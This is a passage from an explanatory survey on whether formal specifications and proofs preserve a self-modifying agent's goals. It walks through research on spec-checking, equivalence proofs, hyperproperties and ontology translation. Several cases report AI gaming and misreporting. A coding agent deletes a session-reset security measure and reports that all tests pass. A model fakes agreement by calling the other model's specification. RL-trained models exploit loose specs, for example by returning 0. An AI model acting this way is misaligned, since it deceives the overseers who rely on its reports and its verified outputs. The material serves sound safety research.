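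Zhai and colleagues also tested whether a language model can find defects that a proof checker accepts. For each of 12 programming tasks, they prepared two versions of the code and proof, one sound and one with a planted defect. All 24 versions passed the proof checker. There were four types of defect: a postcondition that was too weak, an extra proof rule without justification, a mismatch between the program and what was proved, and a wrong definition of the programming language. One planted rule skipped a faulty piece of code and asserted the result the code should have produced.

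GPT-5.6 Sol then audited each version without knowing which were defective. It found 10 of the 12 defects and raised no false alarms. The audits for the other two produced no report because the provider had run out of capacity, but it found both defects on a second try. These results are encouraging, but the researchers planted the defects themselves and one of them supplied the correct labels. With only 12 defects, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%, even counting the two retries as successes.

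Real defects may be harder to notice. In the same project, an AI audit raised concerns about a verified function that splits text into words. The proof was correct for a specification that defined whitespace as four characters, but the Python implementation that the specification was meant to describe recognises 29.

### Asking the user where the candidates differ

A user who has to approve a specification could read it line by line, but the common-elements case suggests that even experts miss things this way. TiCoder, a system for generating code with a language model, asks about concrete examples instead. It is the work of Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and asks the user about the tests that divide the candidates most evenly.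 The score for a test is

s = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

where p is the number of candidates that pass it and f is the number that fail. If three candidates pass and two fail, s is 2/3, and if all five pass, s is 0. For the shared elements of two lists, a useful question is whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" has ruled out every candidate that keeps duplicates.

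Fifteen programmers took part in the user study, six from industry and nine from academia. In each of three tasks, they had to pick the correct program from five suggestions or say that none was correct. With no help, they were right 40% of the time. When an assistant first asked them whether two tests should pass or fail, and removed the programs that disagreed with their answers, they were right 84% of the time. Lahiri cites this rise as evidence that a little formalization helps a lot. The effect was statistically significant, but each participant used each assistant only once, on short functions with known correct answers.

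A third version of the assistant asked users to supply the expected output themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no help. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer agreed with it. When the assistant hid the answer and asked for it, half of the participants wrote 3. Given that answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, because none of them returns 3. Fakhoury and colleagues consider this a critical risk and recommend letting users skip questions. In their larger evaluation, TiCoder improved the accuracy of generated code by an average of about 46 percentage points, but the answers came from the reference solution, so the simulated user never made a mistake.

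A good question about the refrigerator would be "Twenty vials arrive, and a minute later the refrigerator is empty. Is that acceptable?" TiCoder's method would produce this question only if some candidate programs accepted deliveries and others refused them. If every candidate keeps expired vials, no test about expiry can distinguish them, so the user never sees a question about it.

### Writing the specification twice

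Two people who separately formalize the same request are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so comparing their specifications can reveal errors in either. The comparison is worthless if they share their work. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, demonstrated this with the numerical eligibility criteria of clinical trials. One language model wrote a specification in Dafny, another wrote a program, and the verifier checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the specification. When both models started from the same list of extracted facts, they agreed on the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases.

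Maji then had each model read the original text independently, using 96 trial documents. Even when GPT-4.1-mini produced both the specification and the program, agreement fell to 59.3%. The two readings contradicted each other in 26.4% of cases, and in most of the remaining disagreements one reading had missed a criterion. A pair of newer models agreed only 34.4% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the prompts. The model writing the specification was told to keep to the literal wording, while the model writing the program was told to include thresholds that the text only implied. If a text said "adults", only the second model had reason to write "age at least 18". Agreement also doesn't prove that the readings are accurate, since both can contain the same mistake.

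One of the apparent agreements was fake because GPT-4.1-nano had written a program that called the other model's specification and returned its answer. The program passed verification for every possible patient, even though the model had not worked out the criteria itself. A search of the program's text for the specification's name revealed the call.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used independent formalizations to look for coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. Coding agents given such tasks rarely report the problem. In one example, the task asked an agent to preserve a security measure that resets a user's session identifier, but somebody had altered a test to pass only without that measure. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed. If the tests had been the formal specification, the agent's code would have met it.

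SpecGuard has three agents. The first reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. The second translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to correct them. The third writes a connector, a piece of code that feeds each test's inputs to the specification and compares the results. Lean then checks a proof of

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

which means that no program f can satisfy both. For instance, one description required years to have four digits, so that year 1 appears as 0001. An altered test demanded 001. No program can print both, and Lean confirms it.

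Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and the best rate of conflicts proved in Lean was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also compared SpecGuard with a panel of five judgements per task from GPT-5.6 Sol. The panel wrongly cleared 39.8% of the altered tasks, while SpecGuard with the same model wrongly cleared 8.1%. SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts than the panel, 57.0% against 60.2%, but it returned "inconclusive" for most of the remainder, which the panel never did. It also raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks, 6.0% against 2.3%. SpecGuard's advantages are that others can recheck its proofs and that it can leave a case undecided.

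The proof covers only the two translations, so someone still has to compare them with the originals. An expert examined 60 of the successful certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one spurious case, the connector reported a failure without reading what the test required, so the theorem would have held for any test. Of the 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking. They also ran SpecGuard on 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. It detected nine conflicts, eight of them with a Lean proof, wrongly reported no conflict in one case, and left twelve unresolved.

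Looking for contradictions would not expose the refused deliveries. Suppose a second engineer writes "the clinic has at least 40 usable vials". A well-run refrigerator satisfies both this and the original specification, so the two do not conflict. The engineers would have to check whether the original implies the new condition. It does not, because the program that refuses deliveries satisfies the original but not the new condition. Biyani and Dvijotham made this stricter comparison on 187 small programming problems that already had human-written specifications, and Lean proved 180 of the generated specifications equivalent to the human ones.

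### How well language models write specifications

Designers of a self-modifying agent may want a language model to write the specification as well. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 581 programming-contest problems. The models wrote preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. The researchers converted these into ordinary code to run on test cases, including "hacks", the inputs that human competitors had devised to break each other's solutions.

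The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The other leading models did so for 51.1–57.8%, and models with public weights for 21.5–25.5%. All these models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Their errors match several rows of the table above. For example, a specification for finding the first position of a number in a sorted list might not require the position to be the first, or might exclude valid lists with repeated numbers. Success rates fell as Agarwal and colleagues added tests, so a score based on a few tests is probably too high. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

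The results are worse when the model can see faulty code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions paired with C programs, 903 of which were incorrect out of 1,403. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug or because the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into it. Making the model work out the requirements before it saw the code did not fully solve this. A method based on reasoning about the program in ordinary language predicted whether the code matched the description better than the formal specifications did.

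This supports settling the specification before the agent rewrites any code. An agent that wrote a specification to suit its new code could prove almost anything about itself. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes a related risk when models write the specification first, since an error in it can change the objective of all the code that follows.

Models have become much better at the other half of the job, writing code that provably meets a given specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older test of proofs in Dafny, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Adding an English description of what the program was for made no significant difference. The benchmark would count code as a success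 even if the specification it provably met was mistaken.

### Whether a better specification removes the problem

For narrow functions, conforming to a good specification is largely enough to preserve the goal. The division specification allows only one answer, and the common-elements specification was one logical symbol away from being right. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* describes a larger example, 3DGen, which turns the published descriptions of network message formats into formal ones and generates verified code to read the messages. It has done this for 20 standard formats. The goal here is already close to a mathematical object, because engineers have agreed in writing on what counts as a valid message.

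The refrigerator agent has a broader goal. To stop it refusing deliveries, the designers could require at least 40 vials in stock at all times. The agent could meet this requirement by never releasing the last 40 to the nurses. The designers could then also require that any nurse who asks for a vial receives one. If the refrigerator holds exactly 40 vials and a nurse asks for one, no program can meet both conditions until the next delivery, so the designers have to decide whether the reserve or the patient comes first. That decision is about what they want, and they may not have made it before the two conditions conflicted. Expiry dates, different types of vaccine and the choice of which patient receives the last dose raise similar questions.

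A stronger version of the reply does not need a complete specification. Let S be the set of behaviours the specification allows and G the set the designers would accept. A proof of conformance is enough whenever S ⊆ G, even if S leaves out many good behaviours. For example, the designers could forbid any change to the handling of deliveries and let the agent alter only the compressor threshold, between 3.5 and 7.5 °C, so that a rewrite could not make the system refuse deliveries. This restriction makes rewrites safer but rules out every improvement outside the permitted range. The designers must still judge whether every permitted threshold is acceptable, including whether a rewrite might lose some unwritten benefit of the old one.

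Nobody can prove S ⊆ G directly, because G is not a formal object. The designers can write a formal version, G′, and prove S ⊆ G′, which is worthwhile if G′ is shorter or easier to understand than S. But G′ is also a specification, so someone still has to compare it with the goal. Almost any programmer could do that for a sorting routine, perhaps in a minute. If the goal is "the clinic has usable vaccine", only the people who run the clinic can say whether G′ is right, and they can judge only the consequences that somebody thought to show them.

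## Choosing between conformance to the specification and equivalence to the old code

The old code may do useful things that the specification doesn't require. Its designers had the goal in mind when they wrote it, testers tried it in situations that worried them, and the clinic complained when it misbehaved. All of this shaped the code, but only some of it reached the specification. The agent that rewrites the code, however, searches among programs that conform to the specification and picks one for some other reason, such as speed or a lower electricity bill. So even if both programs conform, the new one can miss the goal that the old one served.

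### Counting the programs that conform

Suppose the refrigerator has a battery-powered alarm with three yes-or-no inputs: whether the cabinet is too warm, whether the power is off, and whether the door is open. The specification requires the alarm to sound whenever the cabinet is too warm and to stay silent when nothing is wrong. The clinic also wants it to sound when the power is off, so that someone can move the vaccine before it warms up. If the only problem is an open door, the clinic doesn't mind whether the alarm sounds.

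| Too warm | Power off | Door open | Specification | Goal | Old code | Quietest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| No | No | Yes | Either | Either | Silent | Silent |
| No | Yes | No | Either | Sound | Sound | Silent |
| No | Yes | Yes | Either | Sound | Sound | Silent |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |

The last row stands for four inputs, so there are eight in all. With two possible outputs for each input, there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that the alarm could compute. The specification fixes the output for five inputs and leaves three open, so 2³ = 8 functions conform. The goal fixes those five and two more, which leaves 2 functions. An agent that picked a conforming function at random would serve the goal 25% of the time. Each further input that the goal fixes and the specification leaves open halves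 this share. With 20 such inputs, the share is less than one in a million.

An optimising agent chooses among the conforming functions by its own criterion rather than at random. If it minimises battery use, it will choose the function that sounds the alarm least often, which is silent during a power cut. If it minimises program length, it will probably choose "sound if the cabinet is too warm", which computes the same function and reads only one sensor. In both cases, the chance of serving the goal falls from 25% under random choice to zero. If the agent is designed to warn the staff as early as possible, it will sound the alarm for all three open inputs, and the chance rises to 100%. The result depends on whether the agent's criterion favours the same outputs as the goal for the inputs that the specification leaves open.

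If an agent rewrites code to minimise running time, electricity or code length, there is some reason to expect it to remove useful behaviour that the specification doesn't require, because that behaviour probably used some of these resources. The agent has the same reason to remove work that was of no use to anyone.

### What happens when a model optimises against a loose specification

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs for fixed Dafny specifications. The model earned a full reward if its program verified and a partial reward if it only compiled. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read the model's programs for five of these tasks. For one, Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model's program, which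 returned 0 for every input, verified without solving the problem.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model just called that function. Tan counts this as exploiting the specification too, because the training was supposed to teach programming. But the program gives the right area, so it serves somebody who only needs the area, since a shortcut loses the goal only if the specification leaves out part of that goal.

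Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from loopholes. Tan later trained on the 1,149 of 2,334 tasks that another language model had rated as reasonably faithful and not too easy. The best held-out reward in that run was 24.7%. These tasks were harder as well as better specified, so the difference between 58.1% and 24.7% doesn't measure the effect of the loopholes either.

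In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against a deliberately weakened verifier while an exact verifier scored every output. In every replication, the model had a lower true score than a control model trained on the exact reward, and in most of them the difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that optimising against a loose check gives worse results than optimising against an exact one, but it does not show that the model would have done better with no training at all.

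### Properties that compare runs

In the alarm example, the specification omitted part of the goal. A rewrite can also lose a property that the specification, taken as a whole, does have. This can happen through refinement, the step from a specification to something more definite that meets it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of its possible runs, where a run is the sequence of states the system passes through. One system refines another if every run of the first is also a possible run of the second. If T is the set of runs the specification permits and T′ is the set of runs of the new code, conformance means that T′ ⊆ T.

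Many requirements apply to one run at a time, such as "the temperature never goes above 8 °C". Let P be the set of runs that satisfy this requirement. If every run that the specification permits is in P, then

T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P

and the new code satisfies the requirement too. The argument works for any property of single runs and any number of refinement steps.

Checking that the new code refines the old code, meaning that every run of the new code was possible in the old, is not enough for requirements that compare runs. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and outputs one bit, and the specification allows the output to be 0 or 1. The old code outputs a random bit. Writing each run as (secret, output), its possible runs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so somebody who sees the output learns nothing about the secret. The new code outputs the secret itself. Its runs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), both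 possible in the old code, so it refines the old code as well as the specification, yet anyone who sees the output now knows the secret. Detecting this change requires comparing the runs in which the secret is 0 with those in which it is 1.

The agent could make this change just to speed up the code, without any interest in the secret, because generating a random bit takes time and the secret bit is already in memory. Morgan (2006) describes the general form of this refinement, in which a program that may choose any value for a visible variable becomes one that copies a hidden variable's value into it.

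Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of runs is a member. Secrecy and average performance are examples. Suppose a specification permits two runs, with response times of 0.5 and 1.3 seconds. Their average is 0.9 seconds, which meets a requirement that the average over all runs be at most 1 second. A rewrite that keeps only the slower run still conforms to the specification, but its average of 1.3 seconds violates the requirement.

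Refinement preserves any hyperproperty that removing runs can never break. Clarkson and Schneider prove that these include every hyperproperty whose violations always show up in a finite number of unfinished runs. One example is the requirement that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start continue to look the same. Refinement preserves this strict form of secrecy, but the old code violates it too, because its random output can differ between two runs that start out looking the same.

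Security researchers call the loss of secrecy the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows how little freedom a program needs to leak a secret. In one example, a specification requires a login system to list every account once, in any order. A malicious developer writes code that sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a guess the developer controls, and in descending order otherwise. Every list meets the specification, but each request can halve the range of possible passwords, so 20 requests are enough to find one password among a million.

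The designers could prevent this by requiring ascending order. More generally, they could write a complete specification, which allows only one output for each input. Jaeger and Hardin consider this an impractical way to protect secrets, partly because no general procedure can decide whether a specification is complete. A complete specification also covers only the output. In another of their examples, the code returns the right list but waits 10 or 20 units of time, depending on how the password compares with the guess. They add that "paradox" may be too strong a word, since refinement is meant to constrain what a program returns, while secrecy depends on how the program computes it.

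### Proving that the new code does the same as the old

If the old code has benefits that nobody wrote down, one solution is to prove that the new code is equivalent to it, meaning that both programs have the same observable behaviour on every input. Only the alarm function that the old code computes passes this check, so the alarm still sounds when the power fails, even though power isn't in the specification.

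Compiler developers have the most experience with proving that rewritten code is equivalent to the original, because a compiler rewrites programs to make them faster without changing what they do. They can prove once that a compiler handles every program correctly, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert set out to do. Or they can use translation validation, which *ForTress* (2026) describes as checking the result of one compilation without proving anything about the compiler itself. Translation validation suits a self-modifying agent better, because nobody has to understand how the agent came up with the rewrite.

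*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a tool that checks new code against the old code for LLVM, the software on which many compilers rely. A language model proposes a proof or a counterexample, and Lean checks it. In one example, the old code divides n by a, rounds down, and then divides the result by b through repeated subtraction. The new code divides n by a × b in one step. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old code gets 33 and subtracts 4 from it eight times, while the new code computes 100 / 12, which also rounds down to 8. The proof uses the invariant that the number of subtractions so far plus the number still to come equals the new code's answer.

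Trivet proved all 74 valid changes in the test set correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The exception replaced a loop that adds up n copies of x with the product x × n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and an earlier overflow has made x invalid, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns an invalid value.

In the cases used to compare costs, a proof cost an average of $1.47 for code without loops and $2.93 for code with loops. These costs are low, but the programs were small. Trivet handles only integer operations and one simple kind of loop. It does not yet cover memory or floating-point numbers, both of which an agent's own code would normally use.

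Even compilers don't guarantee full equivalence. Some operations, such as division by zero, have no defined result in LLVM, and compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. Liao and colleagues therefore require the new code to match the old only where the old code's behaviour is defined. Even if the old code happened to do something harmless after a division by zero, the new code may do anything.

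If two programs have exactly the same set of runs, every hyperproperty of the old code carries over, including secrecy. But this guarantee covers only what the description of a run includes. A program that outputs the secret bit 90% of the time and the opposite bit 10% of the time has the same four possible runs as one that outputs a random bit. Comparing the two sets would miss this leak unless the runs included probabilities, and would miss a timing leak unless they included times.

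Equivalence also preserves the old code's faults. If the old alarm had a bug that kept it silent when the power was off and the door was open, the new alarm would need the same bug to pass the equivalence check. The check also blocks improvements in behaviour. At 6 °C, the refrigerator's old code runs the compressor and the rewrite with the 7.5 °C threshold does not. The two are therefore not equivalent, and the agent could not use that rewrite to save electricity. The agent could only make the code compute the same decisions more efficiently.

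### Proving that only a declared difference has changed

A less restrictive option is to have the agent declare where the new code will behave differently and prove that it behaves the same everywhere else. If D is the set of inputs in the declared difference, the proof has to show, for every input x, that:

- if x is not in D, new(x) = old(x)
- if x is in D, new(x) meets the specification

In the alarm example, suppose D contains only the input where the door is open and nothing else is wrong. Two functions pass, and both serve the goal. If D contains all three inputs that the specification leaves open, eight functions pass, and one chosen at random again has a 25% chance of serving the goal. The benefit therefore comes from keeping D small and having someone examine it.

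For the refrigerator, the agent would declare that the compressor command changes for readings from 5 °C to just below 7.5 °C, and that every other decision stays the same. This excludes a rewrite that refuses deliveries, because the old code accepts them and the agent has declared no change there. The reviewer judges one change in the compressor's behaviour instead of the whole program.

That person also has to consider the consequences of the change, which the proof doesn't list and which can be large even when the declared difference is small. The proof compares the two programs' decisions for the same reading, but in use the new code lets the cabinet get warmer. The readings will therefore differ, and so will anything that depends on them, including the safety margin below 8 °C.

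Proofs that relate two programs, or two runs of one program, are called relational. A common method is to combine the two into a single program that executes both and then prove an invariant about the pair. Clarkson and Schneider show that if violations of a hyperproperty always show up in at most k unfinished runs, for some fixed k, then proving the hyperproperty about one system amounts to proving an ordinary invariant about k copies of that system. To check the program with the secret bit, one would run two copies with the same random bit, one with secret 0 and the other with secret 1. The old code outputs the same bit in both copies, but the new code outputs 0 in one and 1 in the other, so its proof correctly fails.

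Other researchers have strengthened refinement itself. In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic add the condition that an implementation may leak a secret only if its specification also leaks it. For concurrent programs that share data, *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives a stronger form of refinement that preserves all hyperproperties. But *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) reports that techniques designed for sequential programs can miss leaks in concurrent ones, because they ignore intermediate steps that another program can observe.

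| | Conformance | Equivalence | Declared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm functions that pass | 8, of which 2 serve the goal | 1, the old one | 2, both of which serve the goal, if D is the open door alone |
| What it preserves | Single-run properties that follow from the specification | All observable behaviour, including unwritten benefits and old faults | All observable behaviour outside D |
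| What it blocks | Violations of the specification | Every observable change, including repairs | Every undeclared change |
| Main cost | Writing a specification that covers the goal | A proof about two programs, which is hard if their structure differs | The same kind of proof, plus a person's judgement of D and its consequences |

### When full functional correctness is enough

Conformance can rule out a great deal that nobody thought to forbid, even though it has looked like the weakest of the three guarantees so far. Suppose a web service adds positive numbers, and someone has proved that it returns only positive numbers, whatever request it receives. If a request could make the service run an attacker's code, that code could return 0. The proof rules out returning 0, so no such request exists. The designers didn't have to list the ways of breaking in, and the proof also covers methods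 that nobody has invented yet.

In *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, Appel argues that software that protects other software, such as an operating-system kernel, needs a proof of full functional correctness, meaning that it does everything it should, not just that it is safe. He reports that several projects have shown such proofs are possible for kernels, cryptography and compilers.

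The argument works against a takeover because an attacker who can run any code can always produce some output that the specification forbids. A bad rewrite may deviate much less and still meet the specification. For example, a service that returned 1 for every request would satisfy a specification that only requires positive numbers. The specification "return the sum of the numbers" excludes both this rewrite and the takeover, because it allows only one answer to each request. A service that meets it also can't leak a secret through its answers, since they depend only on the request.

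Full functional correctness protects the goal if the specification correctly defines every output that matters to the goal, and if any unwanted behaviour involves something the proof describes. Proofs often don't cover timing or mismatches between the specification and the world. For these reasons, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* treats formal verification as one layer of defence among several.

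These conditions are realistic for a program that adds numbers or encrypts a message. For the refrigerator, a specification that fixed every output would have to state the compressor command for each temperature reading. Any two programs that met it would issue the same commands, so conformance would amount to equivalence. The agent could no longer change the threshold, and the designers would have had to choose the best one themselves.

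## Checking that the specification's terms still refer to the same things

The checks so far assume that a word such as "temperature" means the same thing before and after a rewrite. It may not when the rewrite replaces the agent's ontology, which is the set of kinds of objects, states and quantities its model uses to describe the world. The refrigerator's old model has a single temperature, T, which it uses for every vial. Suppose the clinic adds sensors at the top and bottom of the cabinet, keeping the original one in the middle, and the agent proposes a rewrite whose model has three zones of equal size. When the new code starts, the top zone is at 11 °C, the middle at 5 °C and the bottom at −1 °C.

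The specification still requires every vial to be between 2 and 8 °C, but the new model has no single temperature. The certificate therefore has to define a vial's temperature in terms of the three zones, which it can do without changing the specification's wording. If the definition uses the mean of the zones, the temperature is (11 + 5 − 1) / 3 = 5 °C, and the specification holds. If it uses the zone the vial is in, vials at the top are too warm, vials at the bottom are too cold, and the specification fails.

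The mean is the easier definition to work with. The old proof relied on the certificate's figures for leakage and the compressor. If these figures describe the cabinet as a whole, they also apply to the mean, because heat that passes between two equal zones warms one as much as it cools the other. They may not apply to a single zone, which can also gain heat from a warmer neighbour. So if the new code compares the mean with its threshold, every step of the old proof still holds, whereas a proof about separate zones would need new measurements. However, if the specification refers to the mean, it would still hold if the zones drifted to 20, 5 and −10 °C, because their mean is 5 °C.

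Researchers call the general task of connecting an agent's goal to a new model, without changing what the goal leads the agent to do, ontology identification. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that this is a range of problems that vary in difficulty. One group concerns granularity, and the refrigerator example belongs there because the new model describes the same cabinet in finer detail.

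### Why a proof cannot fix what its words refer to

An interpretation assigns things in the world to the symbols of a specification. A valid proof guarantees that its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes its axioms true. This is why a computer can check a proof about vaccines without any information about vaccines. It also means that the proof does not determine which of these interpretations is intended.

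The philosopher Hilary Putnam built an argument on this in the 1970s and 1980s. *The model theoretic argument* summarises its simplest version, which swaps the objects that words refer to. For example, each vial in the clinic can be paired with a bottle of lemonade in a café. "Is in the refrigerator" is then read as true of a bottle whenever it is ordinarily true of the paired vial, and true of a vial whenever it is ordinarily true of the paired bottle. "Is between 2 and 8 °C" is reread in the same way. Every sentence that was true on the ordinary reading is still true, because the swap changes which objects the words apply to without changing how the words relate to one another. A proof that everything in the refrigerator is cold enough therefore still holds when its words refer to the lemonade, even if the lemonade is warm.

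Adding axioms does not block the swap. The designers could add that "temperature" refers to whatever causes the sensor's reading, as in causal theories of reference. Putnam called every proposal of this kind "just more theory", because the added terms, here "causes" and "sensor", need an interpretation too, and another swap can reinterpret them.

David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses two requirements. A causal theory requires the right causal relation between word and thing, rather than an interpretation that makes some sentence about causes true. Whether that relation holds does not depend on anyone having written it down. Lewis admits that a defender of such a theory can never win the debate, because the sceptic can always ask how the words of the latest answer got their reference, but the answer may still be correct. He preferred a different constraint,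 which he took from G. H. Merrill. Some classes, such as things made of silver, have boundaries that follow real differences in nature, and these classes are more eligible for words to refer to than a random assortment.

Putnam and Lewis disagree about what fixes reference, but on both views the text of a theory is not enough to fix it. In the refrigerator, the symbol T is linked to the world partly by the wire from the sensor and partly by the routine that copies the sensor's reading into the program. A rewrite can replace that routine without changing a word of the specification.

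Lewis's constraints exclude the lemonade, but they don't settle whether T refers to the mean temperature or to the temperature of one zone. The readings that the old code stored as T came from air in the middle of the cabinet. On a causal theory, T might therefore refer to the temperature of the middle zone, which is 5 °C, and the specification would hold while the vials at the top spoiled. Eligibility doesn't help either, since both are ordinary physical quantities. Lewis accepts that this milder kind of indeterminacy exists, in which the rival interpretations have much in common. His example, from Hartry Field, is "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity has two quantities that the word could refer to, and each fits part of what Newton's followers said. A new world model is much more likely to cause this milder problem than the lemonade problem.

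### Translating a goal into a new model

The agent might work out the translation itself by comparing the two models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to do this. The agent starts with an ontology, O₀, and a utility function, U, that assigns a number to each state in O₀. It then comes to believe that a new ontology, O₁, is more accurate, but U is not defined on the states in O₁. De Blanc's method constructs a map φ from the new states to the old ones and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to, written U∘φ.

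The correspondence may be uncertain, so φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state s is then an average:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summed over the old states o

According to De Blanc, φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to doing so.

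De Blanc formalizes this using models with a finite number of states. The agent's possible actions and observations are the same in both models. For each action x, a matrix P₀ˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one old state to another, and a matrix A₀ gives the probability of each observation in each old state. P₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. A second map takes old states to new ones. He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

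The criterion borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, which here means that each model can stand in for the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into the old model with φ, predict the result there with P₀ˣ, and translate back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what P₁ˣ predicts directly. De Blanc measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

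D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) )

This is 0 if the distributions are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to the outcomes that p makes likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(P₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹P₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(P₀ˣ ‖ φP₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which the sizes of the matrices do not allow. This version follows his explanation in words.)

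He tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for the best maps from random starting points, and the best φ from ten runs was:

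| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Observations are enough to match the ends of the corridor, because the ends look different from the places between them. Those middle places all look alike, so matching them requires comparing the effects of actions. A step left from new place 2 leads to new place 1. The map translates new place 2 as old place 2, and a step left from there leads to old place 1. That translates back to new place 1, so the prediction is correct. If the map had translated new place 2 as old place 3, the same step would have ended in the middle of the corridor instead of at the end.

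New place 3 has no good counterpart in the old model. A step left from it should lead to new place 2. In the old model, the agent has a 0.496 chance of starting from old place 3, and a step left from there leads to old place 2. φ⁻¹ then translates old place 2 as new place 2 with probability 0.715. The correct outcome therefore gets a probability of only 0.496 × 0.715 = 0.355, which adds ln(1 / 0.355), or about 1.04, to the total being minimised.

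Multiplying a utility function by the matrix gives its values in the new corridor. De Blanc did this for the right end, and the same matrix gives the other two rows.

| Old goal | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end (place 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand at place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Stand at place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

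The goal of standing at the right end carries over as most people would expect. An agent that wanted to stand at place 3 would now go to place 4, since each is one step from the right end of its corridor. In general, the map preserves the distance from whichever end is nearer, so for place 2 it preserves the distance from the left end.

Whether that is correct depends on why the designers chose place 3. If they wanted the agent beside a light switch one step from the right end, it should go to new place 4. If they wanted it beside a charger two steps from the left end, it should go to new place 3. If they wanted it two thirds of the way along, it should go between new places 3 and 4. Neither the old model nor the new one differs between these cases, and the method uses only the models' structure, so it will send the agent to place 4 in all three.

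De Blanc's program found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve, so an agent that stopped at a different one might have translated its goal differently. He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies, and he leaves open how to handle continuous quantities and replacement sensors, both of which the refrigerator has. An extension that covered them would probably translate the three zones into their mean, because the mean responds to leakage and the compressor just as the old T did. Neither the old dynamics nor the sensor readings include temperature's effect on a vaccine.

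### Goals that need no translation

Defining the goal entirely in terms of percepts, the inputs that the agent receives, avoids the problem because these stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works like this, as do the agents in some theorems about self-modification. De Blanc rejects the approach because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and percepts are only a proxy for those effects. For example, "the middle sensor reads between 2 and 8 °C" means the same thing in both models of the refrigerator. But it is true even when the zones are at 11, 5 and −1 °C, and the agent could keep it true by cooling only the sensor.

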